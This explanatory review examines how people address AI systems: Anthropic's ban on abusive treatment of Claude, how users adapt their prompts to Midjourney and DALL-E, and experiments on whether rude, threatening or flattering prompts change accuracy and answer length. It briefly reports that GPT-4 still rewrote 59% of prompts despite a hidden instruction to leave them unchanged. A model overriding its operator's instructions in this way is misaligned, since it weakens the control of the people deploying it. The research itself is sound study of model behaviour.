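The two emphatic repeats in Kim and colleagues' study are only weak evidence of how common shouting is. People who had shouted at ChatGPT may have preferred to submit other conversations, and the count excludes messages in capitals that did more than repeat the prompt, like the tenant's.

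### Anthropic's ban on cruelty to its models

On October 8, 2026, Anthropic announced a new rule on how people may treat its models, described in Shanklin's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026). The rule took effect on November 12 as part of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers people who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps or other companies' products.

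Sood writes in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (2026) that everyday frustration, criticism, disagreement and legitimate testing are still allowed. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) gives a similar list. The tenant's single outburst after a real failure would be allowed because it isn't sustained, but insulting Claude for an hour for fun might not be.

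Claude can end a conversation when a user is abusive, and this is the usual penalty. NEWStalk 870 tells readers that abuse will get them banned, but Sood notes that the new rule doesn't explicitly mention bans. A ban is still possible because Anthropic can suspend users under its general policy.

Because the rule exempts ordinary frustration, it should directly affect only a small part of what people type after a bad answer. It could have a wider effect if people read only the headlines and think all swearing is now forbidden. If they stop swearing but remain just as dissatisfied, a word list like the one in Claude Code would falsely show an improvement. They might instead write a clearer correction, which would give Anthropic better information than an insult, or they might just leave.

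Ended conversations would also affect comparisons like Searchable's. When Claude closes a chat, the user can't reach a solution in it, so the conversation is counted as both hostile and unresolved. If the user then opens a new chat and gets a good answer, that success is counted in a conversation with no swearing. This would widen the gap between rude and calm users even if insults didn't affect the quality of answers.

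Searchable's messages end in September 2026, before the announcement, so they could serve as a baseline. Suppose derogatory words to Claude later fell from 20 to 15 per 10,000, while those to ChatGPT and Gemini fell from 20 to 18. The ban could then account for at most about three of the five words in Claude's drop, provided that each chatbot had kept the same users and Claude hadn't improved more than its rivals.

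## Do users learn to write for one particular model?

People who keep getting poor answers may learn what a particular model responds to and start writing that way, like the tenant who opens new chats with "80 words at most". The best evidence comes from image generators, mainly Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E, because someone who wants a picture of a fox in the snow will often try several times and change only the wording. Chatbot logs are poor evidence because the task usually changes along with the wording.

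### What changes over a series of attempts

To study Midjourney threads, Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected 693,528 prompts that people had posted in a public beginners' channel in early 2023. They removed prompts that included pictures, weren't in English or had no matching image, which left 169,620 prompts from 30,394 users. Midjourney answered each prompt with four small images, and the user could request a larger version of one, or "upscale" it. The researchers treated this request as a sign of satisfaction, though people sometimes enlarge a picture because it is so bad that it's funny. Users upscaled an image from 25% of the prompts.

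A program then sorted the prompts into threads. It put two consecutive prompts in the same thread if one contained the other, or if the words they shared made up more than 30% of the distinct words in the pair. The results agreed well with the researchers' own sorting of 500 prompts. Most threads were short, and the average length was 1.58 prompts.

Prompts that led to an upscale differed slightly from the rest:

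| Average per prompt | Upscaled | Not upscaled |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 16.67 | 14.78 |
| Words per sentence | 14.19 | 12.63 |
| "Magic words" as a share of all words | 0.109 | 0.096 |
| Repeated words as a share of all words | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| Perplexity | 2,173 | 2,855 |
| Concreteness (1 = abstract, 5 = concrete) | 3.26 | 3.26 |

The researchers call stock phrases such as "8K" *magic words*. They identified 175 by looking for words that appeared at least 1,000 times in the prompts and at least 100 times as often as in Google's collection of books. Upscaled prompts contained about 1.8 magic words on average, compared with about 1.4 in other prompts.

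*Perplexity* measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. The researchers used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. If a prompt has $N$ words $w_1, \dots, w_N$, and GPT-2 gives each word a probability $p$ based on the words before it, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

A prompt with a perplexity of 2,173 is as hard to predict as a series of words drawn at random from 2,173 equally likely ones. (Language models work with pieces of words, but the idea is the same.) Both groups of prompts are odd text by this measure, since captions that another model wrote for the same images had average perplexities of only 356 and 455.

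Don-Yehiya and colleagues tracked how prompts changed within a thread by averaging each feature at every position from first to tenth, using the 645 threads with at least ten prompts. Prompts became longer and more repetitive, with longer sentences and lower perplexity. These changes had mostly levelled off by the tenth prompt. The share of magic words fell at first, then rose, and was still rising at the tenth prompt.

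Human conversation partners tend to do the opposite. In experiments where one person repeatedly describes a picture so that a partner can pick it out of a set, the descriptions become much shorter because the two develop shared names. Midjourney did not adapt from one attempt to the next, so its users had to do all the adjusting.

Some Midjourney prompts got shorter, however. Don-Yehiya and colleagues separated the threads whose last prompt was longer than the first from the rest. The threads that grew had started with short prompts and the others with long ones, but both groups ended at similar lengths. The researchers suggest that a certain range of lengths works well with Midjourney, and that users move towards it from both sides.

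Chance probably explains part of this pattern. If prompt lengths only varied by chance, threads that started with a very short prompt would tend to get longer, and threads that started with a very long one would tend to get shorter. The researchers argue that the result isn't automatic, since stocks that rise during a day didn't start out cheaper than those that fall. But prompts probably have a usual length to return to, while stock prices have no usual level. Still, chance alone would make the growing threads end about as long as the shrinking ones began, and vice versa. Instead, the two groups ended at about the same length, so users probably did move towards a common length.

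### Missing detail or the model's language?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues think that users were both adding missing details and adapting to Midjourney. Prompts and sentences grew longer, which suggests added detail, as does one thread in which a "boy" became a "young man 18 age" who "types with laptop". The concreteness scores don't add support, since the words in upscaled prompts were no more concrete than those in other prompts.

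Magic words, such as "8K", and repetition suggest that users adapt to the model. Both add little information, yet they took up a larger share of the prompt as a thread went on and prompts got longer. If magic words described something visible, they should also have been more common in the captions of upscaled images, but they made up 4.8% of the words in those captions and 4.9% in the captions of other images. This is only a rough check, because a captioning model might never write "8K" about any picture.

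The evidence for model-like language is weaker than it looks. The list of magic words includes "dinosaur", "watercolor", "logo" and "curly", which all describe the picture's content or appearance. A user who adds "watercolor" has supplied a missing detail. The perplexity scores come from GPT-2, so they show that prompts became more predictable to a language model, not that they suited Midjourney better. Longer texts also tend to have lower perplexity, as the researchers acknowledge.

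They repeated the thread analysis on prompts for Stable Diffusion, another image generator, using 1,045 threads of ten or more prompts. The other trends reappeared, but the steady rise in magic words did not. The list of magic words came from Midjourney prompts, so it may have missed the ones Stable Diffusion users relied on. Or the rise may be specific to Midjourney and its community.

All the effects are small. A classifier given only the prompt predicted whether the user had upscaled an image with 58.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing. A classifier given only the images was slightly less accurate, at 55.6%. The comparison between upscaled and other prompts also mixes different users, so if experienced users write longer prompts and upscale more often, upscaled prompts will be longer even if length doesn't improve the image. The thread analysis avoids this problem by following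 the same users over time, but threads of ten or more prompts make up only 0.6% of the total and come from unusually persistent people.

### An experiment with two versions of DALL-E

We can't tell from logs whether a model caused its users to write differently, because people choose their own models and tasks. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, avoided this problem by assigning models at random. In December 2023, they asked people to reproduce one of 15 pictures as closely as possible, and analyzed the results from 1,893 participants. Each participant used one of three image generators: DALL-E 2, the more capable DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting every prompt first. Participants didn't know which generator they were using.

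Participants wrote at least ten prompts within 25 minutes. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best image was among the top 20%. The generators did not retain earlier prompts, so each prompt had to contain the whole request. To score a prompt, the researchers generated ten images from it and averaged their similarity to the target, so one lucky image had little effect on the score. They measured similarity with CLIP, a neural network that turns images into lists of numbers, which can then be compared.

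People using DALL-E 3 got 0.0164 closer to the target on the similarity scale, or about 0.19 standard deviations. They also wrote 24% longer prompts, and the gap grew over successive attempts. The extra words seem to have been descriptive, because nouns and adjectives made up almost the same share of the prompts in both groups (48% and 49%). DALL-E 3 users were also more likely to keep most of their last prompt and refine it.

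The researchers then ran each group's prompts on the other group's model. Let $Q(m, p)$ be the average similarity when DALL-E $m$ runs prompts that people wrote for DALL-E $p$. The total gain splits into two parts:

$$Q(3,3) - Q(2,2) = \underbrace{[Q(3,2) - Q(2,2)]}_{\text{better model, same prompts}} + \underbrace{[Q(3,3) - Q(3,2)]}_{\text{same model, adapted prompts}}$$

Running the old prompts on DALL-E 3 raised similarity by 0.0084, or 51% of the total gain. Replacing them with prompts written for DALL-E 3 added another 0.0079, or 48%. The two parts don't add up exactly because the researchers estimated them separately. About half of the upgrade's benefit therefore came from users changing how they wrote.

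That share depends on the order of the comparison. On DALL-E 2, the prompts written for DALL-E 3 scored only 0.0020 higher than DALL-E 2 users' own, a difference that could easily be chance. If the calculation changed the prompts first and the model second, the prompts would account for about 12% of the improvement and the model for 88%. Both calculations are valid, and they differ because the longer prompts helped mainly when the model could use the extra detail.

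Prompts written for DALL-E 3 did about as well on DALL-E 2 as prompts written for DALL-E 2. They should have done worse if DALL-E 3 users had learned a vocabulary that only their model could use. These users seem mostly to have learned how much detail was worth typing, which is closer to supplying missing information than to finding special wording.

### Why automatic rewriting got in the way

If users have to learn to write for a model, a company might have another model rewrite their prompts. OpenAI did this by default with DALL-E 3, using GPT-4. In the experiment, DALL-E 3 participants whose prompts were rewritten beat the DALL-E 2 group by only 0.0069, so rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%).

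Jahani and colleagues found that GPT-4's rewritten prompts often added details or slightly changed the meaning. That might help someone who types "a cat" and wants an attractive picture. But these participants were trying to copy a target image, such as one of a woman with black gloves and a red shopping basket, and anything GPT-4 added to that scene could only make the copy worse. Participants also couldn't see the rewritten prompts, so when an unwanted object appeared, they couldn't tell that GPT-4 had added it to the prompt. This probably made it harder to learn from mistakes.

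Rewriting may do even more harm than the measured difference suggests. OpenAI provided no way to turn rewriting off, so the researchers added a hidden instruction telling GPT-4 to leave the ordinary DALL-E 3 group's prompts alone. In an earlier version of the paper, Jahani and colleagues report that GPT-4 still changed 59% of that group's prompts, though less heavily.

In a second experiment, in mid-2025, another group of people used the same three generators to design a logo. One brief described a family-owned brewery in Vermont that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley. There was no target to copy, so GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, compared pairs of logos and chose the one that better met the brief.

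| | Copying a picture | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analyzed | 1,893 | 1,857 |
| Extra length of prompts for DALL-E 3 | 24% | 25% |
| Share of the gain from the better model | 51% | 93% |
| Share of the gain from adapted prompts | 48% | 7% (not significant) |
| Effect of rewriting on DALL-E 3's advantage | −58% | +3% (not significant) |

People lengthened their prompts by the same amount in both tasks, but this hardly helped in the logo task. Someone copying a picture can see what is missing and add it to the prompt, but a logo can be good in many ways, so extra description may only replace one acceptable design with another. The measure of quality is also less reliable for logos. The people who judged about 19,000 pairs often disagreed, and for some briefs they agreed no more than expected by chance.

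Given the logo result, a rise in prompt length in logs doesn't prove that longer prompts work better. Users of a better model may write longer prompts even when the extra words do little to improve the output.

### When a new version arrives

A better model could also lead people to write less, because it achieves more with the same words. In fact, Jahani and colleagues' own mathematical framework implies this when writing takes little effort. It gives the quality of a result as $Q = 1 - e^{-\theta s x}$, where $\theta$ is the model's capability, $s$ the user's skill and $x$ the effort put into prompts. If each unit of effort costs $k$, the best amount is

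$$x^* = \frac{1}{\theta s}\ln\left(\frac{\theta s}{k}\right)$$

With $s = 1$ and $k = 0.01$, raising the model's capability from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the optimal effort from 7.8 units to 5.5. Yet participants wrote more for the better model, probably because the formula treats all effort alike, while in practice a new model may be able to use kinds of detail that the old one ignored.

Midjourney users dropped some words from their prompts and added others after an upgrade. In *Learning to Prompt*, Lin (2025) studied 500 heavy users who had written at least 50 prompts for each of versions 3 to 6. Lin compared each user's last 50 prompts before the release of version 4, in November 2022, with their first 50 afterwards. Users wrote "realistic" and "detailed" less often, because version 4 made realistic, detailed pictures by default. They used more words for colours and photography, such as "neon"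 and "shutter speed", which version 4 handled better than version 3.

The average prompt also grew by 3.3 words, from 19.6. About one of the extra words was a function word such as "a" or "the", as people moved from lists ("fox, snow, dusk") to ordinary phrases ("a fox in the snow at dusk"). So people can also adapt to a newer model by writing more plainly.

The decline of "realistic" in prompts is the clearest sign in these studies that people write for one particular model. The same users probably still wanted realistic pictures, but they asked for realism less once the model produced it without being asked. For many of them the word must have been a workaround for version 3, and a later model trained on those prompts would be trained on the workaround.

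This finding is compatible with the rise of magic words in the thread study, whose prompts date from a period when version 4 was the default. Users could have needed fewer such words overall and still added them after a disappointing picture.

Users can learn some of this from other people. Lin describes websites that show how each version handles different styles, and a public spreadsheet of which artists' names each version recognizes. Forum posts advise people to put the most important words first and warn that the model will probably ignore anything after the 40th word, which would give users a reason to cut long prompts. One of Lin's examples gives some support to the advice about order. A prompt that began with "Pikachu" and ended with "at park" produced a large Pikachu, and reversing the order made the park more prominent. Within a series of attempts, users also tended to change words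 near the start of the prompt before those near the end.

Lin estimates that changes in prompts account for 73% of the difference between pictures from versions 3 and 4, changes in the model for 20%, and a combined effect for the remaining 7%. Lin took the final prompts from 1,000 series of attempts in each version, matched each old prompt with a similar new one, and ran both prompts on both versions. GPT-4o described the images, and another model turned the descriptions into lists of numbers. Lin used these to measure how far changing only the prompt or only the model moved the description from the old picture's towards the new one's.

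The 73% is much too high as an estimate of adaptation because the matched prompts came from separate projects. In one pair, the old prompt asked for a supernova and the new one for an "ethereal celestial cosmic space" with several quality terms. Those pictures would differ even if nobody had adapted. If both sets of prompts had come from the same version, the method would still attribute most of the difference to the prompts, although there had been no upgrade to adapt to. The method also measures how much the pictures changed, not whether they improved. Jahani and colleagues' 48% is more trustworthy because all their participants had the same 15 targets and were randomly assigned a model.

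Lin also estimated how many attempts people save by looking at each picture before writing the next prompt. In a simulation based on landscape pictures, users who had to fix their list of prompts in advance needed 313% more attempts, or about four times as many, to arrive at real users' final prompt. An alternative version of the simulation gave 284%. These figures depend on assumptions about which prompts a user would consider (about 21 or 22 for each picture), but feedback plausibly saves many attempts. This also means that most prompts in a long series are partly reactions to the model's earlier output.

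### What carries over to text models

The evidence on chatbots is less direct. Jahani and colleagues list text generation and programming among the areas that still need research, and they tested only one upgrade. Their results suggest that adaptation should matter most when a request has a definite target, such as code that must solve a specific problem or an email of at most 80 words, and less for a poem or a list of ideas.

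WildChat users settled into habits of phrasing as they gained experience. Zhu and colleagues say their data can't establish causes, so these habits may not be responses to one particular model. They also warn designers that people come to new systems with "strong and sticky expectations" about how to format prompts. An outdated habit may last longer when people ask for text than when they ask for pictures. If a new chatbot writes concisely by default, adding "80 words at most" does no visible harm, so the tenant has little reason to stop typing it.

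Some changes in users' wording come from people's tendency to drift towards the style of whoever they're talking to, mostly without noticing, rather than from learning what works. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found that users in WildChat conversations drifted towards the chatbot's style about as much as people do towards each other, and that the chatbots drifted considerably more towards their users. So if a user and a chatbot sound alike by the end of a conversation, the chatbot may have done most of the adapting. This couldn't happen with Midjourney, which responds with images.

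Other habits, such as writing bluntly to every chatbot, are adaptations to chatbots in general rather than to one model. According to *Mind the Gap* (2025), messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness and formality than messages to AI assistants, and 5.3% higher for grammar, but had about the same amount of detail and emotion.

In text logs, too, people's tasks change along with their wording, the same problem that weakens Lin's 73%. Hicke and Tomlinson counted the different purposes and topics in each quarter of a user's history. Between the first quarter and the last, the number fell by about 10–30% among Bing Copilot users but rose among WildChat users with low or moderate activity. Comparing early and late prompts would therefore mix new habits with new tasks, and the bias could differ between services.

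Chatbots can also use earlier messages in the conversation, so the tenant can revise a draft by typing "shorter", whereas the DALL-E participants had to put everything they had learned into each new prompt. Chat users may therefore get more practice at correcting a bad answer than at writing a first prompt that avoids one.

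## Does a rude or polite tone change how accurate the answer is?

Logs can't show whether the tenant's insult improved the next email, but researchers can test the effect of tone by asking a model the same questions in several tones and counting the correct answers. In most such experiments, tone has changed the score by at most two or three points, raising it for some models and lowering it for others. Most of the larger changes came from extreme insults, threats or flattery, in tests where the model had to reply with only a single letter or number.

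### Eight levels of politeness in three languages

In *Should We Respect LLMs?*, an early test, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote the same prompts at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese, and had native speakers rank them. The politest English version began "Could you please answer the question below?" The rudest included the insult "scum bag" and the threat "you know what will happen if I see any reasons". The test used more than 5,000 multiple-choice exam questions in each language. The English ones came from MMLU, a widely used benchmark that covers 57 subjects and has four options per question.

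| English prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 8 (politest) | 60.0% | 75.8% | 55.1% |
| Level 4 (plain instruction) | 57.9% | 79.1% | 51.7% |
| Level 3 ("You are required to…") | 59.4% | 73.9% | 49.0% |
| Level 2 (curt order) | 57.1% | 76.6% | 51.3% |
| Level 1 (insult and threat) | 51.9% | 76.5% | 28.4% |

GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did clearly worse with the rudest prompt, but their scores varied much less across the other seven politeness levels. In Japanese, GPT-3.5 got its best score (52.0%) from a curt order and its worst (44.8%) from the next ruder level, which added an insult and a threat. In Chinese, its lowest score came from the rudest prompt and its second lowest from the politest.

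GPT-4's scores showed little pattern across politeness levels. They varied by less than one point in Chinese, 2.4 points in Japanese and 5.2 points in English. In English, level 3 scored worst and a neighbouring level scored best, but the two levels ruder than level 3 also scored better than it did. With 5,700 questions, chance would rarely produce a gap as large as 5.2 points, so something in the level 3 prompt probably lowered the score. It may have been the odd instruction to "follow the order and provide the number", which has little to do with politeness. Each level had only one wording per task, so the experiment can't separate the effect of politeness from that of other differences in wording.

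### Two questions out of 50

In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) found that rude prompts got more accurate answers than polite ones from GPT-4o, a newer model. They had ChatGPT write 50 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as mathematics, science and history, then put a short phrase before each one. A very polite prompt might begin "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and a very rude one "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Every prompt, however rude, also included the words "Please answer this multiple-choice question" and told the model to give only a letter. GPT-4o answered each version ten times.

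Dobariya and Kumar (2026) repeated the test in February 2026 for a follow-up with the same main title, published in May. The results were different:

| GPT-4o, 50 questions | Very polite | Polite | Neutral | Rude | Very rude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (October 2025) | 80.8% | 81.4% | 82.2% | 82.8% | 84.8% |
| Repeat (February 2026) | 82.2% | 81.8% | 80.4% | 80.6% | 82.6% |

In the original results, as described in *The Politeness Paradox* (Chong, 2025), the score rose with each step towards rudeness. In the repeat, the neutral prompts scored lowest, and the rudest and most polite prompts scored highest.

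The original gap of four points between very polite and very rude prompts amounts to two questions out of 50. A score based on so few questions is also imprecise. If a model gets a share $p$ of such questions right, the standard error of its score on $n$ of them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.83 \times 0.17}{50}} \approx 0.053$$

So another 50 questions of the same kind would typically have given a score about five points higher or lower.

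Asking the same questions in every tone removes part of this error, because a hard question is hard in any tone. In the best case for rudeness, GPT-4o got two questions wrong after a very polite prompt and right after a very rude one, and no question went the other way. Even then, two questions are too few to show that rudeness helps. If tone made no difference, each would be equally likely to favour either tone, so both would favour the same tone half the time.

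Running the test ten times doesn't solve this. Suppose the effect of tone varies between questions with variance $\sigma_q^2$, and the model's random choice of words adds variance $\sigma_r^2$ to each run. With $n$ questions and $R$ runs, the variance of the measured effect is

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{nR}$$

More runs reduce only the second term. Dobariya and Kumar calculated their p-values (the probability of a gap at least this large if tone made no difference) from the ten run scores. These p-values test whether the gap would recur with the same 50 questions and the same phrases, not whether it would appear with other questions. Chong called chance "an unlikely explanation", which is true only if the questions and phrases stay the same.

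The gap did not reliably recur, even with the same questions. In 2025, very polite prompts did significantly worse than neutral ones (p = 0.002), but in 2026 they did significantly better (p = 0.023). OpenAI may have changed GPT-4o in between. If so, the benefit of rudeness was specific to one version of one model.

Dobariya and Kumar also tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, on the 50 questions. Very rude prompts scored 92% and neutral ones 84%, a gap of four questions. The order reversed on 570 questions from MMLU, where very rude prompts scored 67.0% and neutral ones 70.9%, so relying on the 50 questions alone would have meant recommending the wrong tone.

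### More questions with the same phrases

*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used phrases from the original experiment with 1,446 questions from six subjects. It tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, comparing very rude prompts with neutral and very polite ones. The very rude prompts produced less accurate answers in 27 of the 36 comparisons, more accurate answers in five and equally accurate answers in four.

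This is weaker evidence against rudeness than it looks, because the comparisons overlap. Each very rude score is compared with both the neutral score and the very polite one, so a single unlucky result can count as two losses. Only three of the 36 differences were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two if tone had no effect. All three were in philosophy or law, where neutral prompts scored 1.9 to 3.2 points higher than very rude ones.

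Cai and colleagues averaged the ten runs for each question and then compared tones question by question, so their margins of error reflect the number of questions. When they pooled the subjects into sciences and humanities, very rude prompts lowered accuracy by about 0.9 percentage points on average across the three models, or roughly one question in 110. They found no significant effect for Gemini in any comparison. Dobariya and Kumar note that a Wharton School team found that politeness sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

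### When the model can explain its answer

For their 570 MMLU questions, Dobariya and Kumar added two more extreme tones. The flattering prompts included phrases like "you are never wrong". The threatening prompts included "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you" and the insult "worst of all scumbags". The model again had to reply with only a letter.

Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's score from 82.4% to 71.2%, or about 63 fewer correct answers. This drop is far larger than chance would produce. Even if threats had changed the result on 200 questions, with each change equally likely to help or hurt, the net change would typically be about 14. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite lost 6.7 points with threats and 10.4 with flattery, so a kind tone can also reduce accuracy. Threats raised the score of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash by 1.3 points, or seven or eight questions.

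The paper doesn't report how often a model refused or replied without a usable answer letter. A model that responds to "I will destroy you" with only a remark about the threat gets no marks, even if it could have answered correctly. This may explain some of GPT-5-nano's 63 lost questions.

In July 2026, the same researchers published another test with 570 MMLU questions and the same four models. Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, told the models to reason step by step before choosing a letter. They also wrote new phrases for all seven tones. The effect of threats almost disappeared for GPT-5-nano and changed direction for three of the four models:

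| Score after a threat, compared with neutral | Letter only (May) | Step by step (July) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.1 points | +0.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | −11.1 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.3 | −1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | −6.7 | −1.2 |

GPT-5-nano now scored 86.9% after threats and 86.4% after neutral prompts. The chance to reason step by step plausibly explains why the gap was so small. A model that explains itself first can base its answer on several hundred words of its own reasoning, mostly about the question, instead of answering straight after reading the threat and the question. Reasoning also made the tests easier, raising Flash Lite's score after neutral prompts from 70.9% to 88.2%.

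But other things changed too. The new threat was milder, saying that the model's "environment will be wiped" but not calling it a scumbag. The neutral prompt had no introductory phrase in May but had a 20-word instruction in July. The researchers also turned off the Gemini models' hidden reasoning and removed most of the randomness from the answers of three of the models. To find out which change mattered, they would have to run the May threats with step-by-step answers and the July threats with letters only.

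### Is it the rudeness or the request for a short answer?

Kumar and Dobariya were mainly interested in cost. AI companies charge by the *token*, a word or piece of a word, and longer answers use more of them. The average length of an answer varied much more with tone than accuracy did:

| Average tokens per answer | Polite | Neutral | Rude | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 277 | 270 | 223 | 261 | 261 |
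| GPT-5-nano | 1,366 | 1,216 | 1,199 | 1,278 | 1,234 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 939 | 800 | 725 | 798 | 942 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2,195 | 1,222 | 1,652 | 1,822 | 1,605 |

The study's headline figure, that tone changed output by up to 44.3%, comes from Flash Lite, whose answers were that much shorter after neutral prompts than after polite ones. Rude prompts made Flash Lite's answers 35% longer than neutral ones did, so the figure doesn't show that rudeness shortens answers. Kumar told Quiroz-Gutierrez that rude and threatening language produces shorter responses, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its longest answers after threats.

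For the other three models, the rude prompt did produce the shortest answers. But it said "Do not waste my time or give any extra text", and the second half is an instruction to be brief, which a polite user could also give. The very rude prompt included a similar instruction, to answer "without any useless commentary". The comparison therefore changes both the tone and the request. The tenant's outburst had the same problem, since it combined an insult with a reminder of the word limit.

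GPT-4o's results suggest that the request for brevity matters more than tone. The rude prompt cut its answers by 47 tokens compared with the neutral one. The threat, which demanded an instant answer but didn't forbid extra text, cut them by only nine. But the very rude prompt told the model not to add commentary and also cut only nine or ten tokens, so the wording of the request must matter too. The neutral prompt itself asked for a short answer ("the single letter corresponding to the correct option"), so it isn't a clean baseline.

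Separating the two effects takes four prompts: neutral and rude, each with and without a request for brevity. If $L$ is the average length of an answer, the change from a plain neutral prompt to a rude one that asks for brevity splits into two parts:

$$L_{\text{rude, brief}} - L_{\text{neutral}} = \underbrace{[L_{\text{neutral, brief}} - L_{\text{neutral}}]}_{\text{request for brevity}} + \underbrace{[L_{\text{rude, brief}} - L_{\text{neutral, brief}}]}_{\text{rudeness}}$$

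Suppose the neutral prompt gets a 300-token answer, the neutral prompt with a request for brevity gets 220 tokens, and the rude prompt with the same request gets 215. A researcher who compared only the first and last would attribute the whole 85-token difference to rudeness, which accounts for only five tokens of it.

These numbers are invented, but a test of six models found a similar pattern. *Does Being Rude to AI Work?* (Bennett, 2026) compared polite, neutral and hostile prompts. Rudeness seemed to make answers shorter, but much of that effect disappeared once tone was separated from instructions to keep answers short. The article appeared on the blog of Arize, which sells software for testing AI systems and has an interest in persuading developers to run such tests. The finding is still plausible, because a model that follows instructions should write less when asked to.

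Yin and colleagues' prompts for writing summaries had a similar flaw, because the length instruction changed along with the tone. The politest prompt included "You don't need to write longer than that", while a ruder one included "Never write longer than that." This stricter wording may partly explain why GPT-4's summaries shrank from 68 words at the politest level to 61 at the rudest. The summaries matched the reference texts about equally well at every level.

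### Why would tone matter at all?

Yin and colleagues suggest that rude prompts lower accuracy because models learned from human writing, in which people cooperate less with someone who insults them. They compared Llama 2 with its *base model*, which predicts text but has not had the further training that makes it a chatbot. The base model scored 54.7% with the politest prompt and 51.2% with the rudest, a drop of 3.5 points, while the chatbot's score fell by 26.7 points. Most of the sensitivity to tone therefore seems to come from the further training, so human writing alone is unlikely to explain it.

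That training also teaches models to refuse. In a separate test, where models judged whether sentences were positive or negative, Llama 2 tended to refuse the rudest prompts and explain why at length. If it also refused exam questions, part of the drop to 28.4% would come from refusals rather than worse reasoning.

In 2026, Dobariya and Kumar proposed that tone affects how much effort a model puts into a question. They suggest that a threat switches Gemini 2.5 Flash into a deeper thinking mode but makes GPT-5-nano focus on safety checks. They call these modes speculative, and their evidence is that Flash Lite's response times varied by as much as 40% between tones. But longer answers also take longer to write, so response times alone don't show that the model changed modes.

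They also note, in support, that Gemini 2.5 models send each token through only some of their internal components, known as experts. But choosing which experts process a token is different from deciding how long to think about a question. A bigger weakness is that the theory can explain almost any result, by saying that the model thought harder when a threat helps and that safety checks interfered when it hurts. A useful version would have to predict, before any testing, which models will answer more accurately when threatened.

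The July results offer a little support, because the benefit of threats for Gemini 2.5 Flash disappeared once the researchers turned off its hidden reasoning. But they had also changed the phrases and the answer format. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) measured hidden reasoning directly. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged search results, it used 120% more reasoning tokens after rude prompts than after neutral ones, but its judgements were least accurate after the rude prompts.

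Kumar and Dobariya looked more closely at 25 questions that Flash Lite got right after a neutral prompt and wrong after a rude one. In about 20 of them, it chose a plausible but wrong option, often after taking a shortcut. In a physics problem about an object launched from a moving truck, the rude prompt led it to apply a standard formula and ignore the truck's speed. After the neutral prompt, it worked through the full calculation and checked all four options.

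Such examples can mislead, because the researchers chose cases in which the rude prompt had failed. The overall gap was 3.0 points, or 17 questions, so Flash Lite must also have got about eight questions right only after the rude prompt, against the 25 it got wrong only after that prompt. A split of 25 to eight would happen by chance about once in 200 tests. That is decent evidence of a real effect, though weaker than it sounds because rude was the worst of six tones that the researchers compared with neutral. The result also doesn't show that the insult caused the shortcuts, since the rude prompt had told the model to answer "immediately".

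### Newer models and other kinds of task

Multiple-choice tests become less informative as models improve. GPT-5-nano got more than 99% of the original 50 questions right in every tone, so no tone could have raised its score by a full question. A test needs harder questions, or a task graded on a scale instead of as right or wrong.

Zhang and Li used such a task to test newer models than those in the exam experiments, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Eight models rated how relevant a passage was to a search query on a scale from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of human experts. They used three wordings for each of five levels of politeness to check whether an effect came from the tone or from a particular phrase. The full set had 3,498 query-passage pairs, but the three most expensive models rated only 40% of them.

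Tone barely changed most models' agreement with the experts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-5.5 scored 0.374 with neutral prompts, 0.375 with rude ones and 0.366 with very deferential ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.497, 0.508 and 0.485, in the same order. The exception was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which rose from 0.430 with neutral prompts to about 0.484 with both rude and very deferential ones.

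DeepSeek's improvement probably doesn't mean that it understood the passages better. With neutral prompts, it gave much higher ratings than the experts, and both rude and deferential prompts made it stricter. Zhang and Li express this with two quantities: $\Delta$, the gap between the model's average neutral rating and the experts' average, and $D$, the change in the model's average rating when the tone changes. The change in its distance from the experts is

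$$A = |\Delta + D| - |\Delta|$$

If a model rates passages 0.5 points too high and a rude prompt lowers its ratings by 0.2, then $A = 0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2$, and agreement should rise. If the model had started 0.5 points too low, the same prompt would give $A = 0.7 - 0.5 = +0.2$, and agreement should fall. Across the seven models without built-in reasoning, agreement tended to rise when $A$ was negative. This pattern held when $A$ was calculated from one half of the queries and agreement from the other (correlation −0.68, p = 0.019).

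Zhang and Li think this could explain why some earlier studies found that rudeness helps and others that it hurts. Their explanation seems doubtful for multiple-choice exam questions, because choosing an answer doesn't involve being strict or lenient. The idea matters more where companies use models to grade answers and then train other models on the grades. Changing the tone of the grader's instructions could raise or lower all the grades without making them more accurate.

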